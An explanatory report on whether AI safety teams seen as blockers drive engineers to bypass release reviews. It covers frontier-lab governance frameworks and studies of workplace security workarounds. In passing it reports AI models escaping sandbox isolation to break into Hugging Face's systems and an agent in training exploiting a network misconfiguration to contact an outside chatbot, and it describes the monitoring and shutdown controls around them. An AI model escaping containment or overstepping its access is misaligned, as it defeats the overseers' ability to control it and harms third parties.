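# When safety teams are seen as blockers: do engineers route around them?

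## Who checks a model before release, and what going around them means

Companies that develop advanced AI models have a safety function, made up of the people who find and limit the risks those models create. Some test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, some guard the computers it runs on, and some review products for harm to users. They can often refuse or delay what engineers and product managers want to do, which raises the question of whether refusing makes colleagues go around them, whether they then lose influence, and whether dangerous models get out as a result. Developers currently rely heavily on these internal checks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. According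 to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how ready its developers are to hold it back, whether by choice or because they are forced to, once they see signs of trouble.

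### From training to release

A model is in use long before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese press account of the document.

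During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are environments with no route to the internet and few permissions. The company says it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm at this stage, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It tightened both after July 2026, when models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a check done only before public release would not have covered it. In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning improves a model through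 repeated trial and scoring). It was still working on a framework for doing this.

Internal deployment begins when employees take the model out of the sandbox and use it for real work. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI treats this step as a large change in risk. Beforehand, staff test whether the model bypasses security restrictions, and they replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how it tends to behave. OpenAI continues to monitor everything the model does. Engineers who use Codex must generally also run a tool that judges risky operations and hands them back to the user.

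External deployment gives a model many more users, including people who want it to do harm. OpenAI adds safety evaluations and automated attacks on the model, publishes the results, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Reviewers also go back over the monitoring alerts raised while employees were using the model, so internal use provides evidence for the release decision as well as being a risk in itself.

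### Who reviews, who recommends and who decides

OpenAI uses two sets of rules. The older is the Preparedness Framework, its method for handling the most serious risks, which OpenAI (2026) in May called the foundation of its approach. The newer is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adapts that approach to Californian and European law. Under the newer framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk (what remains after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. Staff must justify in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The document does not give the name or title of the person who decides, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules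 after the Hugging Face breach* that the Preparedness Framework was being rewritten. Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying it when it rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees decisions at each stage.

Anthropic is more explicit about who decides. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks of its models every three to six months and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who answers for the policy, then receive the draft and "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit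 Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. The one exception is that both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The procedure contains no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

In the first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone, because a developer that pauses by itself may leave the least careful companies to set the pace.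 It would still "strongly consider" pausing. The change matters to a reviewer inside the company because she can refuse by citing a fixed rule, but when the decision depends on weighing risks and benefits, she has to persuade two executives, and her standing with them counts for more.

Google DeepMind's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest version the company lists in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The rules are based on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Once a model reaches one, the company releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. For some kinds of risk, high-risk internal use requires the same approval. The framework doesn't specify who sits in that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,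 an outside review, calls the governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

All three sets of rules are looser for internal use than for external release. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model could get around oversight. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment but relies on its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, for internal use. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model when its risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report, which at a minimum includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Practice may be stricter than these minimums. OpenAI describes a review before internal deployment, and Anthropic's August *Risk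 Report* (2026) has a section on its own review.

### Posture is one thing, authority another

The frameworks mostly cover a safety function's authority, or what it can compel. They cover little about its posture, or how its members behave towards the people whose work they check. Reviewers with a gatekeeper posture wait for requests, examine them, and refuse or delay the ones they dislike. Those with an enabler posture join a project early and help the team reach its goal more safely.

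How helpful a safety team is and how much power it has vary independently. A safety engineer might work with a product team from its first week, write half its tests, and still be able to withhold approval on launch day. A review panel might answer every request with a long questionnaire and a month of silence, yet a vice-president could set its objections aside in one email. Colleagues could fairly call that panel a blocker even though it doesn't stop any releases. Working closely with engineers doesn't determine a team's power either. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from within, but that arrangement doesn't by itself mean that anyone has to wait for their verdict.

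Advice to safety teams tends to confuse a team's attitude with its power. A team that follows the advice to "stop being the department of no" may become easier to work with while keeping the same power to stop a launch. If staff avoid a team that often refuses requests, the cause may be that it takes a month to reply, or that staff know nothing happens to people who skip its review, rather than the refusals themselves.

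### Five ways around a check

A workaround is a way of doing work that departs from the prescribed process, usually without the knowledge of whoever wrote the rules. Most research on workarounds concerns office staff and shadow IT, the software and devices people use for work without approval. There are at least five ways around the checks on a model release, and some of them need no secrecy and break no rule.

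The simplest way to go around the reviewers is to launch something without submitting it for review. That is hard to do quietly with a flagship model, but it is much easier to decide that a change is too small to need review. Google DeepMind runs a full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first judges whether the changes are substantial enough to need another. That is reasonable, since nobody wants a full assessment for every minor update, but it means a version can miss the full assessment because someone misjudged the changes, either honestly or because it was convenient.

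A team can also submit a model too late for a full review. For example, it might send the request five days before a publicly announced launch, when the tests take three weeks. The records would still show that a review took place.

The team can also narrow what the reviewers look at. It can submit the model without the tools that customers will connect to it, or describe a launch as a small trial and widen it the following month. Scope matters because a model's abilities depend on its surroundings. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound because better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, may bring out more abilities. Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. Exemptions like this give a team in a hurry a reason to call its launch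 small.

Appealing to a superior is different, because it is often how the system is meant to work. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the two people who decide, so a product lead who takes a disputed release to him is not bypassing the check. The appeal becomes a way around the check when the executive rules without hearing the reviewers' evidence, or when everyone knows that a refusal is only the start of a negotiation.

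The last route is to use the model internally. While reviewers hold back the public release, the team uses the model on the company's own code. Given how the frameworks treat internal use, this will often be allowed, but it can still expose source code and live infrastructure to a model that reviewers have just held back.

Anthropic has a channel that could reveal some of this. Staff can report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and can report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets an update every quarter. But the channel is for reporting noncompliance, and a late request or a flattering description of a launch may not break the policy.

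### What a check has to get right

A release check can fail at three points: reach, detection and stopping power. Reach is the share of dangerous releases that reviewers get early enough to examine properly. Detection is the chance that reviewers recognise the danger in a dangerous release they examine. Stopping power is the chance that, once they have recognised it, the company holds the release or makes it safe. A dangerous model gets through if any one of these fails, however strong the other two are.

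The five routes weaken different parts of review. Not submitting a model removes reach, and so does using it internally if no review covers that use. Late submission also removes reach, since reviewers don't have time for a proper examination. Narrowing mostly harms detection because reviewers examine the wrong thing, even if they do it well. Appeals affect stopping power, since they usually come after reviewers have recognised a danger and objected.

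At the research stage, work can continue long after monitoring detects a problem. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September 2026 an AI agent in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now describes a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, but a person must first order the stop.

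### The three claims

The worry about blockers is a chain of three claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

The first claim is that refusals cause evasion. Supporting it would take evidence that people go around reviewers because of the refusals, and not because of slow answers, confusing forms or a deadline that would have led them to skip any reviewer. Evidence from office workers is also harder to apply here, because an employee can install an unapproved app alone in a minute and nobody releases a frontier model that way.

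The second is that a safety team loses influence when colleagues bypass it. But colleagues may instead bypass a team because it already had little influence. Bypassing a team might even strengthen it, if managers find out and respond with firmer rules.

The third is that lost influence lets dangerous releases through. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of influence lost. A team can lose reach, when it stops receiving early invitations to projects, or the power to stop a release, when executives routinely overrule it. A popular team that hears about everything and never objects would score well on most measures of influence, but it might not stop any releases.

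## How employees come to work around security rules

Researchers have studied how people get around checks in offices and hospitals for far longer than they have at AI developers. Their findings fit together as a sequence. A rule slows down an employee's main task. She weighs the burden of complying, finds a reason why breaking the rule is acceptable this time, and adopts a workaround. Her line manager, who needs the same work finished, lets it pass. The security team hears no complaints and assumes that the rule is working. This sequence is a reconstruction, because none of the studies below followed the same people through every step, and the evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones.

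### Rules that get in the way

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) gives the fullest account of how office workers get around security rules. It is based on interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. Their jobs ranged from network maintenance to marketing and finance, and none ranked above middle management. The interviews lasted about 50 minutes each and covered what employees knew about the company's security policies and how they had found them in practice. The interviewers did not encourage anyone to admit to breaking the rules, but many employees did.

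Fifty-three people said that security measures blocked their main task. Filters, for example, stopped documents they were expecting from outside the company. Forty-three said they got past such obstacles by using practices the company did not prescribe. Forty-seven described security procedures that slowed their work. One of them moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, because this was quicker than following the policy and the employee had no encrypted stick.

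Thirty-eight people made their own arrangements because IT support was slow to respond or to set up access to a system. Thirteen interviewees mentioned staff using each other's accounts for this reason. One new team member used other people's logins for about four months, until he got his own access when he was about to leave. People also worked around smaller burdens. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, and twelve kept working copies of files on their laptops because of problems with the company's remote connection.

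In most of the cases that Kirlappos and colleagues describe, the obstacle was an automatic block, a slow process or a missing tool, rather than a person's decision to refuse a request. This makes it harder to blame workarounds on refusals.

The counts come from volunteers at one firm and aren't a reliable sign of how common each behaviour was in the company, although Kirlappos and colleagues treat them as one. The company advertised the study in its staff newsletter, its chief information security officer encouraged people to take part, and the researchers scheduled the first 120 who replied and paid them the equivalent of $40. People with a grievance about security, or a particular interest in it, had more reason to reply than their colleagues did. The counts also include only people who mentioned a behaviour in a loosely structured conversation, so someone who did not mention a workaround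 may still have had one. The interviews can show that these behaviours occur in an ordinary large company, and what the people involved think led to them.

Later work suggests that the company was not unusual. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2015), in *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization*, interviewed staff at a different organisation and found similar practices. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis on the subject (2016) drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations.

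### What compliance costs

People break security rules for different reasons, and a friendlier security team could remove only some of them. In *Comply or die is dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) examined the reasons 126 employees gave. Some did not know about the rule or the risk behind it. Some found that complying took up too much of their working day. Others could not comply because the approved way of doing the job did not work.

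Employees who know a security rule and are able to follow it decide whether to comply based on the burden it imposes. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or anticipated for themselves, as well as those they saw for the company. The paper likens their willingness to put up with security to a financial budget, which a company can spend well or badly. According to the paper, people comply up to a certain point and then less and less.

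*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of lecture slides by Sasse, describes the burden of compliance in more detail. Complying takes physical and mental effort. It can also interrupt the main task, so that the employee loses time, has to start again or fails to finish. The employee weighs this burden against the risk of punishment and the company's possible loss of money or reputation, each of which counts only as much as the employee thinks it likely. Sasse adds that the perceived burden matters more than any measurable one, and that the burden builds up from one task to the next.

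Because these demands add up, a safety team could make its own process quick and pleasant and still find that people avoided it. One of Sasse's examples is a user who spends 30 minutes a day logging in. If that person then meets a two-minute encryption step, she may skip it. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer might ignore a short safety questionnaire because the legal, privacy and purchasing departments had already made demands on his time.

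The budget is a metaphor that fits what the employees described, but seventeen interviews cannot show where the threshold lies or prove that effort put into one rule reduces compliance with another. Its main use is to draw attention to the total burden of the rules. A company that takes it seriously would drop some minor rules so that people have patience left for the important ones.

Some employees lose patience with security rules without breaking them. Sasse lists staff who stop answering email from home, do without a company laptop, avoid working with outside organisations or resign. The company loses work in these cases, but a security team that counts only violations would not notice.

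### Finding a reason

Most employees who break a security policy don't think of themselves as rule-breakers. Criminologists use the term neutralisation for the reasoning that lets someone accept a rule in general and still feel justified in breaking it. *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) brought the idea into information security, where researchers had mostly studied whether the threat of punishment deters people.

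Siponen and Vance gave respondents short stories about employees who broke a policy, and asked how likely they were to do the same. In one story, a manager copies a customer database to an unencrypted drive so that he can work on it while travelling. In another, a new employee leaves her account open for colleagues because her manager told her to. In the third, a man on a business trip shares his password with a co-worker who needs a file. To keep the stories realistic, Siponen and Vance first asked 111 security specialists and managers in Finnish organisations which violations were most common and significant. The 54 who replied put unlocked workstations at the top of the list.

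Respondents also said how far they agreed with statements expressing six kinds of justification. The table shows how agreement with each kind correlated with the stated intention to break the policy. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean they have no straight-line relationship.

| Justification | What the person believes | Correlation with intention |
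|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Breaking the policy is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | A tight deadline or a lack of alternatives excuses it | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | Good work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | It is all right if nobody suffers any harm | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The policy is unreasonable, too slow or too restrictive | 0.45 |
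| Denial of responsibility | The policy is unclear or poorly publicised | 0.34 |

People who expected formal sanctions, and thought they would hurt, were somewhat less inclined to break the policy (the correlation with intention was −0.28). All six justifications were more strongly related to intention than sanctions were.

Condemnation of the condemners is the justification in the table closest to an engineer's complaint that the safety team is a blocker. It is less strongly linked to the intention to break security rules than loyalty to the job is. This suggests that a person could respect the security team and still go around it to get work done. The ranking is rough because the justifications correlate with one another at 0.50 to 0.77, so people who accepted one tended to accept the rest.

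Someone who has already decided to share a password will naturally agree that sharing passwords can be all right, so the decision may have come before the belief. The study measured both in the same questionnaire. Siponen and Vance ran several checks for distortion from this and found no serious problem, but those checks cannot show which came first. No one observed what the respondents went on to do.

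The punishments were also mild. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, a later study that put similar questions to future auditors, notes that the sanctions in this kind of research are typically moderate and don't end careers. An engineer who released a frontier model without the reviewers' knowledge would presumably face worse than a reprimand. The 2010 results can't show whether "I had a deadline" would still work as an excuse when the punishment is that severe.

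### Substitutes, and the managers who allow them

Many people who decide not to follow a rule try to protect the company in some other way. All 118 employees in the multinational understood that they handled important information and that a leak could do damage, and 108 took steps to protect it. Fifteen wanted to behave securely even where they knew of no policy. Twenty said that colleagues' reminders and reactions kept them careful, and one had insisted that a line manager start locking his screen.

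Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the protective measures that employees devise when they find the official ones unworkable. The person who deleted files from an unencrypted stick and those who took some care over where they kept their written passwords were all practising it. These measures are better than nothing, but they address only the risks that the employee understands. Ordinary deletion, for instance, does not stop an attacker from recovering a file. The employee feels that she has dealt with the problem, so she has less reason to ask for help.

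A product team at an AI developer could similarly skip the formal review, run a few safety tests of its own and believe it had covered the risk. If the danger were one that only specialists know how to look for, the tests would find nothing and everyone would feel reassured.

Line managers do much to sustain these arrangements. In the multinational, 62 people said the company did not communicate adequately about security, and 57 said they made sense of its messages by talking to their manager or colleagues. Twenty-nine said managers decided who could see which data. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training, and one based the team's rules on personal beliefs about good practice. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that managers are complicit in shadow security because they, like their staff, care more about productivity. That is plausible, but the evidence comes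 mainly from the people below them, since the study included so few managers.

*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes how nurses experience this tolerance. The fieldwork covered 91 full or partial shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals, plus interviews and focus groups, and appears from its ethics approvals to date from around 2010. Some nurses felt that management tacitly expected them to break policy and "turned a blind eye" when they did, but would abandon them if something went wrong. One temporary nurse, who sometimes had to take charge of a ward's keys against hospital policy, said she would be "hung out to dry" after an incident.

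A manager in that position benefits from the workaround without having approved it. The written rule stays in place, and the hospital can cite it if a patient is harmed. Managers therefore have little reason to ask for a better rule.

Staff on each ward also had their own view of which rules mattered. Nurses who moved between wards said they adopted local habits to avoid disrupting the team. Some admired the stricter wards, while others noted that staff on one of them often worked through their breaks and stayed late because they avoided workarounds. A newcomer who sees this learns within a few days how the ward actually works, even if the training course taught something different.

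### What the security team stops seeing

Some of the multinational's employees reported security concerns. Nineteen worried about how the company managed system access, and one of them knew of five or six people who had left or changed jobs and still had a password. Eight felt that the company had ignored concerns they or their colleagues had reported. One of the eight had reported that a contractor received a laptop that still held a director's information, and said that such reports never get anywhere. Another thirteen saw no attempt to improve security.

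Kirlappos and colleagues found no effective channel for this sort of feedback. The company did not measure how its security rules affected people's work after introducing them, so it could mistake a lack of complaints for success when employees had actually given up reporting problems and found their own ways to manage.

A more recent study shows how people can lose touch with the official route altogether. In *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at the Dutch branch of a large professional services company about shadow IT, which there meant unapproved cloud services, programs that staff installed or built themselves, and personal devices. The survey got 450 usable responses from about 2,000 invitations, and the team then interviewed 32 employees.

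Up to 63% of survey respondents used at least one form of shadow IT, depending on the kind of tool and what they used it for. Not all of this broke a rule, because the survey also asked about private tasks, for which the company's policy implicitly allowed outside tools. About a quarter used a private device or personal email for work. In the interviews, ten people said no approved tool did what they needed, which was the most common reason. Eight cited habit, five described shadow IT as a way past an obstacle such as a blocked website, and four said a client required a particular tool.

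The company had a procedure for getting a new tool approved, but people rarely used it. One manager explained that he did not know who the IT department was, and that if he asked, he might get a "no" and be left without a tool that the client project depended on. He called it "a negotiation you need to win". This is the closest that any of these studies comes to the claim that refusals drive people away, but this manager was put off by the prospect of a refusal, before he had asked IT for anything. He was one of 32 participants, and van Acken and colleagues interviewed nobody from the IT department, so the study cannot show whether IT often refused requests or only had a reputation for doing so.

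Seventeen of the 32 people did not know the policy on shadow IT. Changing how the IT department answers requests would not affect people who don't realise they should make one.

Monitoring only partly solved the problem. The company compared installed software with a list of banned programs, but it could not tell whether someone was using a permitted program for private or client work. When employees installed something from an unknown source, the system asked them for a reason. The same manager said he always answered that he needed it to support a client project. As far as anyone knows, this was true, but the security team could learn very little about the risk from the same answer every time.

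Some staff openly moved risk to where their company could not see it. Seven of the 21 interviewees who worked with clients used laptops that a client had provided, and the client took responsibility for the software on them. Six of the 32 interviewees assumed that their employer's defences would catch any dangerous program they installed or warn them about it, so they took the absence of a warning as a sign that they were safe.

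### How often it happens when someone is watching

Interviews and surveys depend on what people are willing to admit, but in hospital studies researchers can watch staff at work. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, so that a computer can confirm that the right patient is getting the right drug at the right time. Nurses still bypass this check, even though it is quick and the reason for it is obvious.

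Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008) studied the use of these systems in five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings, helped analyse how the process could fail and reviewed computer records. They identified 15 types of workaround. Some left out a step, such as scanning the patient. One put the steps in the wrong order, so the record showed a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. The rest added an unauthorised step, such as scanning a copy of the patient's barcode instead of the wristband.

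Koppel and colleagues linked these workarounds to 31 probable causes. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, scanner batteries failed, wireless connections dropped, and the computer carts were too big for some rooms. A pharmacy might send two small tablets when the system would accept only one large one. Other causes included staff shortages, emergencies, and the belief that the computer would catch any mistake. The researchers found no malice in any of the workarounds and note that some may have been good for the patient, for example when a drug was urgent.

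One month of computer records from four of the hospitals covered 307,698 doses. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of those doses, and on 4.2% of the occasions when it should have confirmed a patient's identity. These figures don't measure how often nurses worked around the system, because an override can be legitimate, as when a barcode is torn and can't be scanned. Some workarounds also leave no override in the records. If a nurse scans a copy of the wristband at the medicine cart, for example, the computer records a normal scan.

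The reasons that nurses entered for their overrides are hard to interpret. Of the 31,772 medication overrides that the researchers could classify, nurses attributed 24,620 to an unspecified scanning failure and only 35 to scanning being slower or more difficult than another method. The equipment may really have failed that often, but a busy nurse also knows which explanation will raise no questions. A hospital that relied on the log alone would conclude that it needed better scanners and had no problem with workload.

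*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), a Dutch study, used observations of 272 nurses in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016 to measure workarounds. The nurses knew someone was observing them but not exactly what the observer was recording. At least one workaround occurred in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 62.7%. Some of these were hardly the nurse's choice, since the count includes cases where the patient had no barcode on their wrist.

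On wards with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times the odds on wards with five or fewer. The odds were also higher in the evening than in the morning. A nurse's experience had no significant association with workarounds, so nurses do not seem to stop using them as they gain experience. An earlier analysis by the same team found that workarounds were associated with medication errors, although being rushed might make both more likely.

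People may not admit to workarounds when asked. In the Australian study, some nurses told Debono and colleagues that they did not use or tolerate workarounds that the researchers saw routinely on the wards, and others lowered their voices to talk about them. If office workers are similar, the multinational's counts could be too low for some behaviours, even though its volunteers may have been unusually interested in security.

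Yet the workarounds were well known in the American hospitals. Committees discussed them regularly, equipment suppliers knew of many, and Koppel and colleagues describe them as "hiding in plain sight". But a committee could know that nurses sometimes scanned a copy of a wristband without knowing which of last night's patients had gone without a proper check. Managers who know about the habit can redesign the system, but that knowledge doesn't help them protect a particular patient whose check was skipped.

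The barcode check was still worth having. Over one year at the four East Coast hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient, or nearly four for every thousand scans.

### How much a check can miss

These studies are mostly relevant to a release check's reach, the share of dangerous cases that reviewers see in time. They show that a check will miss some work if it depends on workers to start it, even when those workers believe in its purpose. Nearly everyone interviewed at the multinational was trying to protect the company's information. An AI developer therefore can't assume that employees who worry about AI risk will always bring their projects to reviewers.

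Records can make a check seem more widely followed than it is. A copied barcode produces the same entry as a proper scan, and a stock answer satisfies an installation prompt. A safety team that measured compliance by counting completed reviews would have the same problem, because releases that worked around review would either be missing from the count or look normal in it.

The cases a check misses are unlikely to be a random sample either. In the Dutch hospitals, workarounds were more common when nurses had more patients. They were also more common for less frequently used groups of medicines, with odds about one and a half times those for digestive and metabolic drugs. If the same holds elsewhere, people are more likely to bypass a check when they are in a hurry or doing something unusual, which are bad times to go without one. For example, a developer that reviewed nine out of ten releases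 might still miss the one that was rushed.

How far these findings apply to frontier models depends on what the workaround involves. Almost all the workarounds in these studies take little effort and are easy to hide. One person can share a password or skip a scan in seconds, usually nothing bad happens, and few people ask about it. Launching a flagship model takes much more effort and is hard to hide, so the findings apply better to smaller decisions around a release, such as a team's choice to connect an internal model to one more system without telling the reviewers.

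## Whether refusals, delays or false alarms drive evasion

Engineers who call a safety team a blocker may have any of four complaints. Suppose an engineer asks to connect a new model to a customer database. The reviewers might refuse, take three weeks to answer, refuse without offering her another way to get the data, or refuse because of a risk she is sure doesn't exist. She might go ahead without permission in any of these cases, but the remedy differs. If refusal itself leads engineers to evade review, the team has to refuse less often, but if the cause is delay, it can refuse as often as before, provided it does so quickly.

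Studies of workplace rules rarely separate the effects of refusals, delays and false alarms, and many ask people what they would do in an imagined situation instead of recording what they did. A few experiments isolate a single cause. Their evidence that refusals make people rebel is weaker than the complaint about blockers would suggest.

### An outright no

Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to resist when people feel that someone is taking away a freedom. The forbidden thing may even become more attractive. If reactance is strong in the workplace, every refusal carries some risk of evasion, even a quick and polite one.

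Lowry and Moody (2015), in *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model (CRCM) to explain opposing motivations to comply*, applied the idea to information security. They studied how 320 professionals in various industries would likely respond to a typical company memo announcing a new security policy. In their model, the organisation's control over its staff encourages compliance, and reactance works against it. The results largely supported the model, so reactance probably plays some part in how people receive security rules. But the study covered likely responses to a new rule for everyone, not to a refusal of one's own request. A personal refusal could cause more resentment, or less if the reviewer had clearly considered the case.

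Forceful wording seems to have only a small effect on persuasion. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses, pools the results of 33 studies of persuasive messages. In these studies, language that threatened people's freedom raised anger compared with milder language, with a correlation of 0.21. Anger in turn had a correlation of −0.23 with how far the message persuaded people. If anger were the only route from wording to persuasion, multiplying the two figures would give an overall effect of about −0.05. A safety team that softened its emails and changed nothing else would therefore probably see little difference.

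The most direct test of a ban found the opposite of what reactance theory predicts, which is that restricting something makes it more tempting. *The psychological reactance dilemma* (Flaugh, 2016) randomly assigned 715 American workers, recruited on Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, to nine versions of a workplace scenario. The versions varied how tightly the employer restricted personal use of social media and what sanctions it used. When the employer both restricted social media and used sanctions, participants were more compliant, less inclined to use it, and found it least appealing.

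This experiment separates refusal from delay because the scenarios varied the restriction without making anyone wait. But it measured stated intentions, and the average could hide a minority who would resist. Most people can also do without personal social media at work, whereas an engineer who can't finish her project without a database has a much stronger reason to go around a ban.

Research on punishment offers a broader, less direct test of whether strictness drives evasion. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations and found that employees who expected harsher punishment complied somewhat more. If strictness led to evasion, they should have complied less. Compliance had a correlation of 0.29 with the perceived severity of formal punishment and 0.33 with its perceived certainty.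 Squared, these correlations mean that severity accounts for about 8% of the variation in compliance and certainty for about 11%. Results varied a good deal between studies, and a few found no relationship or a slightly negative one.

The severity of punishment correlated less strongly with compliance for non-malicious behaviour (0.24) than for behaviour that was at least partly malicious (0.40). For the certainty of punishment, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.30 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. For well-meaning staff, who presumably include most engineers who skip a review, a good chance of being noticed may encourage compliance more than a severe penalty.

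These are correlations, and Trang and Brendel left out the effects of experimentally varied punishments. Employees who already follow the rules may know more about the penalties. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, an earlier and smaller meta-analysis by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, covered 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.11 for the severity of punishment, compared with 0.57 for employees' attitudes. Of those studies, 21 measured whether people intended to comply, and only five measured whether they currently complied, using statements such as "I comply with the policy".

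*Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders* (Shepherd and Mejias, 2016) used a company's internet logs instead. The company first sent employees a mild reminder that its computers were for business use. Non-work browsing fell by 12% but returned to its old level after a week. About a year later, a sterner message told employees that the company was monitoring their browsing and would punish violations. Non-work browsing fell by 33% and was still below its earlier level after three weeks.

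The employees didn't openly defy the threat, but the logs can't rule out quieter evasion, because someone who switched from the office browser to a phone would appear to have complied. The sterner message also announced both monitoring and punishment, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

### A slow answer

In *Please Continue to Hold*, Egelman, Molnar and colleagues tested delay by itself and recorded what people did. In early 2010 they paid 800 Mechanical Turk workers to count how often the word "said" appeared in ten pages of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The workers thought they were trying out new document software, which had no search function and showed one page at a time. For most of them, it paused for ten seconds before each new page. They could wait, or cheat by submitting a number without reading to the end.

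The experiment's eight groups differed in whether they faced the repeated delay, what the progress bar showed them and what they had read beforehand.

| Reason shown during the delay | What people read beforehand | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated delay | General text about the software | 12.6% |
| "Loading" | General text | 26.4% |
| "Performing security scan" | General text | 28.7% |
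| "Performing security scan" | A warning about viruses in documents, and how the scan protects against them | 17.5% |
| "Adjusting document width" | General text | 29.5% |
| "Adjusting document width" | A description of the resizing feature | 27.0% |
| "Adjusting document width" | The virus warning | 24.0% |
| A message about downloading | General text | 26.9% |

An unexplained delay of ten seconds a page roughly doubled cheating. Calling the delay a security scan made no difference unless people also knew what the scan was for. Warning people about viruses did little to reduce cheating when the delay was for adjusting the page width, so the explanation seems to have worked only when it matched the delay.

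The effect of delay is better established than the effect of explaining it. Between the two security-scan groups alone, the difference in cheating (28.7% without the explanation, 17.5% with it) just misses statistical significance by the usual standard. The evidence that explaining helps is stronger when the explained group is compared with all six other delayed groups, in which 27% cheated. In a later survey, people who had received the explanation rated the software's speed about the same as those who had seen an unexplained scan, so they apparently still found it slow but were more willing to tolerate it.

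The experiment may also understate how many people gave up, because workers could abandon the task without pay and Egelman and colleagues couldn't see who did. They suspect this hid part of the effect, since some impatient people would have left instead of cheating.

The task paid 11 cents and the workers owed the company nothing, so the percentages don't carry over to employees with careers to protect. The experiment is still useful because it varied only the delay and its explanation. It shows that people will cut corners to save time even when nobody has denied them anything or accused them of taking a risk.

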